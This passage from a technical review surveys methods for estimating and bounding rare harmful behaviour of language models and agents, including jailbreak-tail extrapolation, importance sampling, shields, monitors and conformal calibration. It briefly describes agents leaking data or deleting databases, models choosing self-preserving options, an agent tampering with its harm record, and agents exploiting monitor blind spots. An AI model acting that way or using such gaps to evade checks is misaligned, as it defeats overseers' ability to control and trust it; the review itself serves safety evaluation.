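Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and under this formula it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. If users sent 100,000 such queries and got one answer to each, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be roughly 10%. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

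Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. To save computation, in most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

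The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in a comparison that went from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Fitting only the top ten works better because ordinary queries provide little information about the worst ones. But the forecast then depends on only ten data points, so one unusual query in the test can change it a lot.

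In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked for system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The researchers used it to forecast the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the worst prompt, would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. However, a choice between two written options may not show what a model would do as an agent.

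All of these forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if this changes, as it would if attackers adapted to the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how sensitive the results could be to such a change. They had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated elicitation probability was about one in a million for one question about spreading xenophobia and 19% for its most dangerous rewording.

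Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Almost every "unseen" query was therefore a rewording of one the forecast had already used, which is an easier test than a new topic or a new kind of attack would be.

Even if the distribution of queries stays the same, Jones and colleagues only checked extrapolations to 1,000 times as many queries. They think the linear trend would continue to billions of queries. But a straight line through ten points cannot show whether a different kind of failure appears at larger numbers of queries, such as a secret phrase that makes the model obey any command.

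### Importance sampling

Extrapolation needs the elicitation probability of each query, and a very small probability takes many samples to measure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced low-probability estimation as a research problem for language models. The task is to estimate the probability of a specified behaviour when measuring it by ordinary sampling would take more computing power than is available.

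Importance sampling is the standard tool. The tester samples from an altered model that produces the harm more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. With N answers from the altered model, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x),

where the sum includes only the harmful answers. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the altered model gives the same answer once in ten, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.00001. A hundred samples should contain about ten occurrences, and the estimate is then 10 × 0.00001/100, or one in a million.

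Angell and colleagues alter a model by steering its activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. They average the activations for harmful examples and for harmless ones, then add a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the model's activations as it writes. They can keep the steered model close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities for each token or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.

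They tried this on 313 harmful requests and five small open models. The estimates mostly agreed with those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure rates of around 1 in 10,000. The experiment also showed why single answers are a poor test. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

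The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But it may still be far too low nearly every time. Suppose an agent leaks data in one run in a million, by email in nine cases out of ten and otherwise by uploading a file. The altered agent uploads a file in 10% of runs but leaks by email only once in a billion. A thousand runs will then contain about 100 uploads and almost certainly no email leaks, so the estimate will be about one in ten million, a tenth of the true rate. The rare email leaks each get a weight of 900, which makes the estimate correct on average, but someone who runs the test once will almost certainly get the low figure.

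Importance sampling is therefore better at showing danger than at showing safety. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being twenty or more times the true probability. A tester can then be 95% confident that the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. There is no similar upper bound on the true probability unless the tester can also bound the importance weights.

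Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address missed paths by training the altered model to raise a substitute signal, such as the probability of a delete command. This signal is useful even if many delete commands are harmless. A penalty for departing from the original model discourages the altered one from concentrating on a few easy paths, and it becomes stronger when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights on the samples can show no sign of trouble while the altered model misses whole groups of harmful answers, and that the penalty cannot recover paths that the substitute signal does not capture.

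They tested the method on more than 300 events with two models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In most of the events, a particular token appeared somewhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. This is a poor stand-in for a disaster, but they could check the estimates against an accurate reference computed from the model's next-token probabilities in ordinary runs, even if the token never appeared. For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

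Importance sampling is harder for long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gives every token a probability 1% higher than the altered one does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 20,000. An agent's run can easily be longer. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering.

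### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event without altering the model. It divides the path to the event into stages, so that reaching each stage from the one before is fairly common, and multiplies the probabilities of these steps. Suppose an agent must pass through five stages, such as getting administrator access and turning off an alarm, before the sixth, which is destroying a company's backups. If 10% of runs reach the first stage and 10% of the runs at each stage reach the next, the probability of destruction is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

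A tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first stage. The tester saves those, makes ten copies of each, and lets the copies continue at random, and about 100 of them reach the second stage. After six rounds, the tester has started 6,000 partial runs and observed about 100 cases of destruction. If the copies behaved like independent runs, the estimate would have a standard error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million complete runs to match that. But copies of the same run share a past, so the real error is larger.

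The method needs a measure of how close an agent has come to causing the harm. Yang and colleagues note that data deletion may have no natural measure of this kind, even though it is clear whether the deletion occurred. An agent that suddenly deletes a database during routine work passes through no intermediate stages that a tester could use.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, get around this by using the model's internal activations as a sign of where an unfinished answer is heading. Their method pauses generation at intervals, groups unfinished answers with similar activations, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two are in a suspicious group. The method makes 50 copies from that group with a weight of 0.0004 each,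 and keeps 50 from the harmless group with a weight of 0.0196 each, so each group's total weight stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

Every token still comes from the original model, and the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, though bad grouping makes it noisier. The tester can also reuse the same answers if the definition of harm changes, whereas importance sampling may fail because its altered model was tuned to the old definition. In experiments on safety-related tasks, the method was more efficient than ordinary sampling for both small and modern large models. An unbiased estimate can still be too low in most runs if the dangerous answers look harmless until their last few words.

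### Estimating from activations alone

Wu and Hilton's original problem differed in that the randomness came from the input. They fed a small model random token sequences and asked how often a particular token would be its top choice for the next one. The models had one, two or four layers, far fewer than a modern language model. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which Wu and Hilton determined by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

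Two of their methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that raised the model's score for the target token. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), recorded the model's final activations on ordinary random inputs instead of searching. It split each record into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This could turn 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counted how many would produce the target. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

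Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD in these tests, but Wu and Hilton had a good reason to stay interested in methods that don't search for inputs that cause misbehaviour. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible by design, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Similarly, a model might have a hidden trigger that no search would find, and a method based on the model's internal workings might still detect that the probability of misbehaviour was not zero.

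*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied multilevel splitting to the same models and the same problem. It measures an activation's progress by how far the target token's score is below the highest score of any other token. The method first fits a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and draws artificial activations from it. At each stage it discards the activations that have made the least progress and copies the rest. It then moves the copies at random, in a way that is consistent with the fitted distribution but never lets their progress fall below the current threshold. The stages continue until the target token has the highest score, and the estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each stage.

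This method returned zero much less often than importance sampling, which frequently failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced the zeros with more reasonable values. Testers could not make that adjustment for a real rare failure, because they would not know its true probability. When Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without the adjustment, QLD performed best among the earlier ones.

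Splitting activations may find activations that no real text would produce. The estimate will also be wrong if the fitted distribution has the wrong tails, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of their most serious underestimates to such errors in the tails. They call the results diagnostic evidence and "not a formal safety-certification method".

### The cost of an underestimate

Which of these methods is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the formula

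r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. For errors of a factor of 100, the penalties are 94 and 3.6. Squaring the difference between the logarithms, by contrast, treats errors in either direction equally.

Parulekar and Liu proposed a family of scoring rules with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. Unlike the formula above, their rules give a finite penalty to an estimate of zero. When the rules penalized errors in both directions about equally, their splitting method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the rules penalized underestimates much more, QLD scored best because its estimates tend to be too high.

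For a harm that nobody can undo, overestimating the risk is usually safer than underestimating it. An estimate that is too high leads to more testing or a delay, while one that is too low can lead to the release of a dangerous model. QLD tends to overestimate, but by an amount that nobody chose and that grows as the target becomes rarer. Parulekar and Liu could measure this amount only because they had the results of 4.3 billion runs. A more accurate estimate with an explicit margin would be easier to defend, but with the splitting method the margin would have to be wide, because that method's errors varied more from token to token than QLD's did.

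### Reach, assumptions and evidence

| Method | Rates reached | Main assumptions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | About 1 in 100,000 replies | Users' requests stay similar; the replay matches the real service | Real use of three models |
| Tail extrapolation | The worst query among up to 1,000 times as many as in the test | The tail keeps its shape; queries come from the same distribution | Larger sets of machine-written queries |
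| Importance sampling and splitting | 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers; 1 in a billion for single tokens | The samples include all the main paths to the harm, or the fitted activations have the right tails | Extensive sampling or calculated probabilities, mostly for small models |

Deployment simulation is the only method whose forecasts have been checked against real use, and it forecasts more common events than the others do. Forecasts of rarer events are harder to check, because testing a forecast of one failure in a billion conversations takes billions of real conversations and a way to find the few that went wrong. A large AI company has that many conversations only after it releases the model. Even then, a grading model that wrongly flagged one conversation in a million would produce about a thousand false alarms for every real failure.

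A developer could combine these methods by taking the openings of real conversations as queries, estimating the elicitation probability of each by importance sampling or splitting, and extrapolating to a year of use. As a step in this direction, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the selection. The combined estimate would be far more informative than a count of zero, and it could reveal that one model is much more dangerous than another even when neither has misbehaved in testing. But it would rely on the assumptions of every method used.

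The extrapolated estimate would also have no known δ. To get an upper limit with a stated confidence, the developer would still have to count violations among replayed replies. By the 3/n rule, a million independent replays without a violation support a limit of about 3 in a million per reply at 95% confidence, even if the extrapolated estimate is one in a billion.

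## Enforcing an outcome bound while the agent acts

A developer can also estimate risk during a run and step in before the harm occurs. To do this, the developer has to turn a limit on whole runs, such as at most a 1.5% chance of ruining a client's files, into a decision about the agent's next action.

### Shields

A shield checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces the ones that are too risky. A probabilistic shield needs a backup policy, a cautious way to finish the run. For each proposed action, the shield estimates the probability of a later violation if the agent takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. If this probability is below a limit, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

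If a shield checks each action separately against the limit for the whole run, the run can still exceed that limit, as the file-tidying agent from the first section shows. Its backup is to take only careful steps, which ruins 0.50% of jobs. A quick step ruins the job 1% of the time and leaves it open 49% of the time, so a quick step followed by careful ones has a risk of 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.005, or about 1.2%. A shield with a limit of 1.5% allows it. If the job is still open, the calculation gives the same result and the shield allows another quick step. The agent can therefore take quick steps every time and ruin 1.96% of jobs. The driving controller that reset its risk budget at every curve had the same flaw.

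*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this mistake by giving each step t its own limit εₜ, with the limits summing to at most ε. If the first step gets 1.25% and the later steps share 0.25%, the shield allows one quick step and then only careful ones, for a total risk of about 1.2%.

Their main theorem is that the violation probability of the whole run is then at most ε, provided the backup alone would keep it below ε from the start. The theorem makes no assumption about the policy that proposes the actions, so the agent may be random, badly trained or hostile.

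As stated, the theorem is slightly too strong, because the backup's own risk also counts. Suppose ε is 1%, and the run begins with an unavoidable step that causes harm 0.9% of the time. The backup is safe after that step, so it meets the theorem's condition. The agent can then add nearly 1% more risk through later actions, each within its own limit, which brings the total to about 1.9%. The shield guarantees that the violation probability is at most the backup's risk at the start plus the sum of the step limits. A designer can restore the intended guarantee by keeping this bound at or below ε.

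RECREG can enforce rules about the order of events, because a small state machine tracks how close the run is to breaking a rule. RECREG's exact mode requires the designer to know all the transition probabilities, and its shield works from the beginning of training. The other two modes learn from experience, one estimating the transition probabilities and the other the risk of each action. Both assume that the harmful effects of a dangerous action appear within a fixed number of steps, as when a car that is too close to stop soon hits the obstacle.

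Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier method that divides the remaining risk among the possible next states. The table gives the share of safe runs and the average reward.

| Task | Required share of safe runs | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1%; −21.4 | 99.0%; −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100%; 1.00 | 97.8%; 0.93 |
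| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7%; 26.3 | 98.5%; 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7%; 0.995 | 99.3%; 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward on every task, and its two results below the required share are within the reported margins of error. In theory, ProbShield uses the allowed risk more efficiently, but it gives the agent a much more complicated set of choices, which makes training harder.

For larger problems, a neural network predicts what will happen after each action. In the Atari game Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG scored higher than the other methods tested and had a low violation rate, but its guarantee applies only if the network's predictions are accurate enough.

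Small errors in the risk estimate add up. If the shield understates the risk by 0.001 at every step, the violation probability over 100 steps can exceed the limit by 0.1. Accurate estimates also take a lot of data. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the guarantee requires the agent to have tried every action in every state about

(H/εₜ)² × |S|

times, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here H is the number of steps within which danger reveals itself, and |S| is the number of states. With H = 10 and a step limit of 0.0001, that is ten billion times the number of states. The agent would also have to collect this data before the guarantee applied.

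### Warnings from a learned model

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that shields depend on knowing how actions lead to harm, which nobody knows in the environments where language-model agents work. One response is to learn a rough model from recorded runs, as *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does for a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

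An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in the recorded runs and turns the counts into a Markov chain. In the example, 184 transitions start with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen. The robot turned on the stove in 31 of them, so that transition has a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, because a transition missing from the recordings may still occur later.

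While the agent works, the model checker PRISM uses a PCTL query to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state. If the probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard intervenes. It can halt the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule and the dangerous transition. For example, if the threshold is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.86, the warning might lead the robot to turn off the stove before leaving, but a warning alone doesn't enforce anything because the agent can ignore it.

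An error bound gives the number of recorded runs needed to estimate the probability to within a margin w of its true value with confidence 1 − δ. For w = 0.1 and 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that driving needs between 185 and 1,016 runs, and household tasks between 530 and about 100,000. They used only 30 runs per scenario, so the bound does not cover any of their results. Even with enough runs, a margin of 0.1 means that a state with an estimated 95% chance of staying safe might really have an 85% chance.

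The driving version of ProbGuard was tested in a simulator whose driving software does not use a language model. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives. Its warnings at that threshold came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, three of them less than a second before. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive. Because the alarms at 0.7 did not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones, only the results at 0.3 are good evidence that ProbGuard can predict violations.

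In the household tests, a language model that is now well out of date, GPT-4o-mini, controlled the agent.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting below 0.9 looks far safer than warning mainly because the agent did so little. Halting led to 0.25 unsafe runs per completed task and warning led to 0.29, compared with 0.68 without ProbGuard. Both interventions clearly helped, but an unsafe rate of 14% is still very high for a robot that uses a stove.

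ProbGuard's estimate can also be wrong because the expert left out an important fact. If the states don't record whether the pan contains oil, ProbGuard assigns the same risk to a pan of oil and a pan of water. More recorded runs won't fix this, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error bound doesn't cover it. The warnings may also change how the agent behaves, making a chain learned from unmonitored runs inaccurate.

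*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns an MDP from the agent's inputs and outputs and keeps updating it while the agent works. The model checker Storm repeatedly recalculates quantities such as the probability of success. The proof of concept monitored a program that repairs software bugs, where a high expected number of remaining steps might mean that the agent was stuck in a loop. Developers still have to define the states by hand. AgentGuard estimates probabilities from observed frequencies and doesn't report a margin of error, so it is least reliable when an agent is new or has just changed.

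A monitor may also combine several imperfect detectors, which can fail together just as redundant programs can. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) calculates upper bounds on the probability of failure that hold for any correlation between the detectors. If a private file leaks only when two detectors both miss it, and each misses 2% of such files, the bound is 2%, because both may miss the same files. In tests on agents that use tools and computer terminals, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones. The bound depends on each detector's error rate, so it would be too low if an attacker found files that the detectors usually miss.

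### Staying close to a trusted policy

The methods above need some way to recognise risky actions. A developer who already has a policy with a good safety record can instead limit how far a new policy departs from it. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, require that the new policy never give an action more than α times the probability that the trusted policy gives it. If the trusted policy's violation probability is at most ε₀, the new policy's violation probability over T steps is at most

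ε₀ × αᵀ.

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, while each action is at most α times as likely under the new policy as under the trusted one. A harmful run of T actions is therefore at most αᵀ times as likely under the new policy, and the same bound applies to the total probability of harm. This argument doesn't require a model of the environment or knowledge of which actions are dangerous. The limit on each action also prevents the new policy from taking any action that the trusted policy would never take.

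The bound grows very quickly with the length of the run. Over 100 steps, a per-step ratio of 1.01 multiplies the bound by about 2.7, and a ratio of 1.1 multiplies it by about 13,800. If each token counts as a step, a language model would have to stay extremely close to the trusted model for the bound to be useful.

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the trusted policy gave an upper limit of 0.9% on its violation probability. They shortened the runs to at most 21 steps to keep the bound small. Even so, a ratio of 1.12 raised the bound to about 10% while reducing the average time to reach the goal by only 2%. At a ratio of about 1.25, the bound reached 100% and so provided no guarantee.

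The new policies were much safer than the bound guarantees. Over the same range of ratios, 1,000 test runs per setting gave upper limits of around 2.5%. A policy trained with the restriction in place stayed at that level even with a ratio of 100, but one trained without regard to safety became much more dangerous. The bound is high because it allows for every change making a harmful run more likely, although most changes probably have nothing to do with the hazard.

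The bound is proportional to ε₀, so if the trusted policy is twice as dangerous as the developer thinks, the correct bound is twice as high. A change in the environment can be much worse, because it can make harmful responses more likely at every step.

A quantilizer also relies on a trusted distribution but avoids the growth over steps if it makes one choice for the whole run. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the trusted distribution by how useful they seem, then picks one at random from the best fraction q. For example, given 1,000 business plans that a careful employee could have written, it might pick at random from the ten with the highest expected profit. An agent that always chose the most profitable plan might pick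 one that crashes the market, if its measure of profit left out that harm.

Restricting the draw to the best fraction q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before. The expected value of any non-negative measure of harm therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q. With q = 0.01, if one in a million of the employee's plans would lead to a disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's would. The limit holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is, or if the ranking puts the disastrous plans at the top. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better at the stated goal.

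This guarantee depends heavily on the trusted distribution. If a model of the employee gives disastrous plans a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the limit on their probability at q = 0.01 rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive actions with q = 0.1 could multiply the expected cost by up to ten billion, compared with up to ten if it chose one complete plan with the same q. But a complete plan has to anticipate everything that might happen, which is difficult for an agent that deals with people.

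### Calibrating a threshold

A monitor may give every task a suspicion score without anyone knowing what probability of harm a score of 0.7 represents. Conformal risk control uses past cases to choose the score at which to intervene. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method from conformal prediction, which attaches reliable error rates to a model's predictions.

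Suppose a person reviews every task of an email agent whose score is above a threshold, and that the review always prevents harm. The developer collects n past tasks, called the calibration set, and finds out which would have ended in a violation without review. For each possible threshold, let k be the number of violations that the reviewer would not have seen. The developer then chooses the highest threshold for which

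(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 tasks and an ε of 1%, k can be at most 9. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next task is also a violation. If losses vary in size, k becomes the total loss in the calibration set, and the extra 1 becomes the largest possible loss.

The method works because the next task is equally likely to occupy any place among the n + 1 tasks. This requires the tasks to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which uses the method to set how cautious an automatically designed controller should be, makes the same assumption. Even a useless suspicion score doesn't break the guarantee, because the calibration compensates by sending more tasks to the reviewer. But if the developer misses violations in the calibration set, the threshold will be too high.

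*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee has no separate δ because it averages over possible calibration sets as well as future tasks. The particular threshold a company uses can therefore have a violation rate above ε. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this with software that marks polyps in medical images and was allowed to miss 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%.

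An average can also hide a group of tasks on which the agent is dangerous. Suppose 95% of tasks are routine and have a violation rate of 0.1%, while the other 5% involve legal documents and have a rate of 18%. The overall rate is just under 1%, so a 1% guarantee holds despite the high rate on legal documents. An attacker who learned of the weakness could send only legal documents, and the overall guarantee would then fail because the tasks would no longer resemble the calibration set. The developer could calibrate a separate threshold for each known group, but each group would need at least 1/ε − 1 calibration tasks, even with no violations, and nobody can list every relevant group in advance.

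In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang apply a related conformal method to coding and web-browsing agents. They also note that such guarantees fail when the distribution shifts. They report a certified limit of 15.4% for a coding agent that was unsafe in 14.2% of tests, but their formula cannot have produced that limit. It takes the 95th percentile of outcomes scored 0 or 1, which is 1 (a limit of 100%) whenever more than 5% of outcomes are unsafe.

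Conformal risk control also assumes that more caution never causes harm. This could be false if more caution sent the reviewer so many requests that they approved everything without reading it. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without this assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the largest possible loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for more general cases.

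In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use calibration to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They record the safe policy's actions and losses, and give more weight to actions the new policy would take more often. From this they estimate the risk for each possible cap on the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. They start with the most cautious cap and relax it only while the estimated risk plus a safety margin stays within the limit. The agent then draws an action from one of the policies and rejects it with a probability that keeps the ratio within the cap.

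The method uses measured losses, so it avoids SPoRt's assumption that every change might be harmful. It worked in experiments on answering medical questions and designing biological molecules. In the molecule experiments, moderate limits on risk sometimes improved the results by avoiding designs that nobody could make. But the guarantee again holds only on average, and it assumes the environment stays the same. A harm that never appeared in the safe policy's data adds nothing to the estimated risk, even if the new policy makes that harm much more likely.

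### Bounding the risk in each situation

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) aim for a limit on the probability of harm that holds in every situation, not just on average. They start from a list of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. They assume that one of the theories is true, without knowing which. Each theory has a prior probability, which is updated using Bayes' theorem as observations arrive.

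The safest approach would be to use the highest probability of harm that any theory gives, but some absurd theory will nearly always predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories from most to least probable and keep only the plausible ones. A theory stays if its probability is at least a fraction c of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The main result is that

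true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

If c is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this holds at all times and for all proposed actions at once. The observations don't have to be independent, and the agent's own actions may influence them.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they predict that an action has a 0.1%, 2% and 50% chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.8%, so a guardrail that applied a 1% limit to the average would allow the action. With c = 0.05, the method keeps the top two theories and gives a bound of 2%, so it blocks the action. With c = 0.005, it also keeps the third theory, and the bound rises to 50%.

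The proof uses the same inequality as the argument about the gambler who bets against a candidate violation rate. One divided by the true theory's probability does not rise on average as evidence arrives, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. There is therefore at least a 1 − δ chance that the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior. Since δ times the prior is more than c, the theory stays on the list in that case.

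This requires the true theory to be on the list from the start with a positive prior probability. A developer also needs some idea of that probability to choose c. If the prior is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, c must be below 0.00005, so the method will keep many alarming theories. If the true theory is missing, the result guarantees nothing, and the highest estimate on the list may be far too low.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. The agent knows ten yes-or-no features of each action but not which of them add to the reward, so there are 1,024 theories. If the reward in a turn exceeds a certain level, an explosion ends the game. With a very small c, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With c near 1, it blocked little, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk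 of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At values of c in between, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk of an explosion per action, because that much risk on every turn would mean a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 turns. Enforcing a limit on the whole run would still require step limits like RECREG's.

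Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. Two concern the inputs to the calculation: how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability, and how to work with partial theories, since a complete theory of the world is too large to use. Two more are computational problems, estimating the theories' probabilities and finding a cautious theory quickly enough for each decision. Another is how to limit excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues suggest using neural networks for much of the computing, so the last problem is how to correct for the networks' errors.

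They also discuss an agent that tampers with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, no observation can distinguish a theory about actual harm from one about recorded harm. A small enough c keeps both theories, so the guardrail can block the first tampering attempt if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harm. After successful tampering, the false record would count as evidence against the true theory.

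The networks' errors may be the hardest of the six problems, because they are unlikely to stay random. An agent that gets more reward when the guardrail approves its actions has an incentive to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the exact maximum over the plausible theories, not to a network's estimate of it.

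## Why a true outcome bound can fail to prevent catastrophe

Even an error-free guardrail would only keep an agent within its stated limit. How much protection that gives depends on whether people can absorb each harm and correct the agent afterwards.

### Where averages are enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of an AI system's decisions can't matter much. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In *Low stakes alignment*, he argues that developers in this setting don't have to anticipate every dangerous situation. If customers start sending a new kind of request and the agent handles it badly, the developer can train it on those requests, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

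In his formal version, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause if the system behaves well afterwards, and k is the number of decisions before retraining catches up. Over T decisions, the system should lose no more than a constant times ρk√T compared with a well-behaved one. Suppose an email agent's worst mistake costs $10 and k is 10. Leaving out the constant, the bound is $100,000 over a million decisions, or an average of 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is $1 million, or 1 cent per decision. But if the worst mistake costs $1 billion, the bound over a million decisions is $10 trillion, which is too high to offer any protection.

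The proof assumes that the developer can measure exactly how good each decision was, and it covers simpler learning problems than training a neural network. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. He also requires that AI systems be unable to quickly corrupt their own training or seize control, since either would stop people from correcting them.

Misdirected emails and minutes of downtime fit this setting well, and an aggregate guarantee is a sensible way to limit them. Christiano roughly divides the alignment problem into low stakes and handling catastrophes, and he says he does not quite know how to formulate the second part, which covers the harms that do not fit.

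### Harms with no later run

An average over many runs is reassuring only to someone who survives to the later ones. Suppose each round of a bet raises a gambler's fortune by 5% with probability 99% and wipes it out otherwise. The expected fortune grows by about 4% a round, so after 500 rounds the average fortune is about 260 million times the original stake. But 99.3% of gamblers have nothing, and the average is high only because the few survivors are enormously rich.

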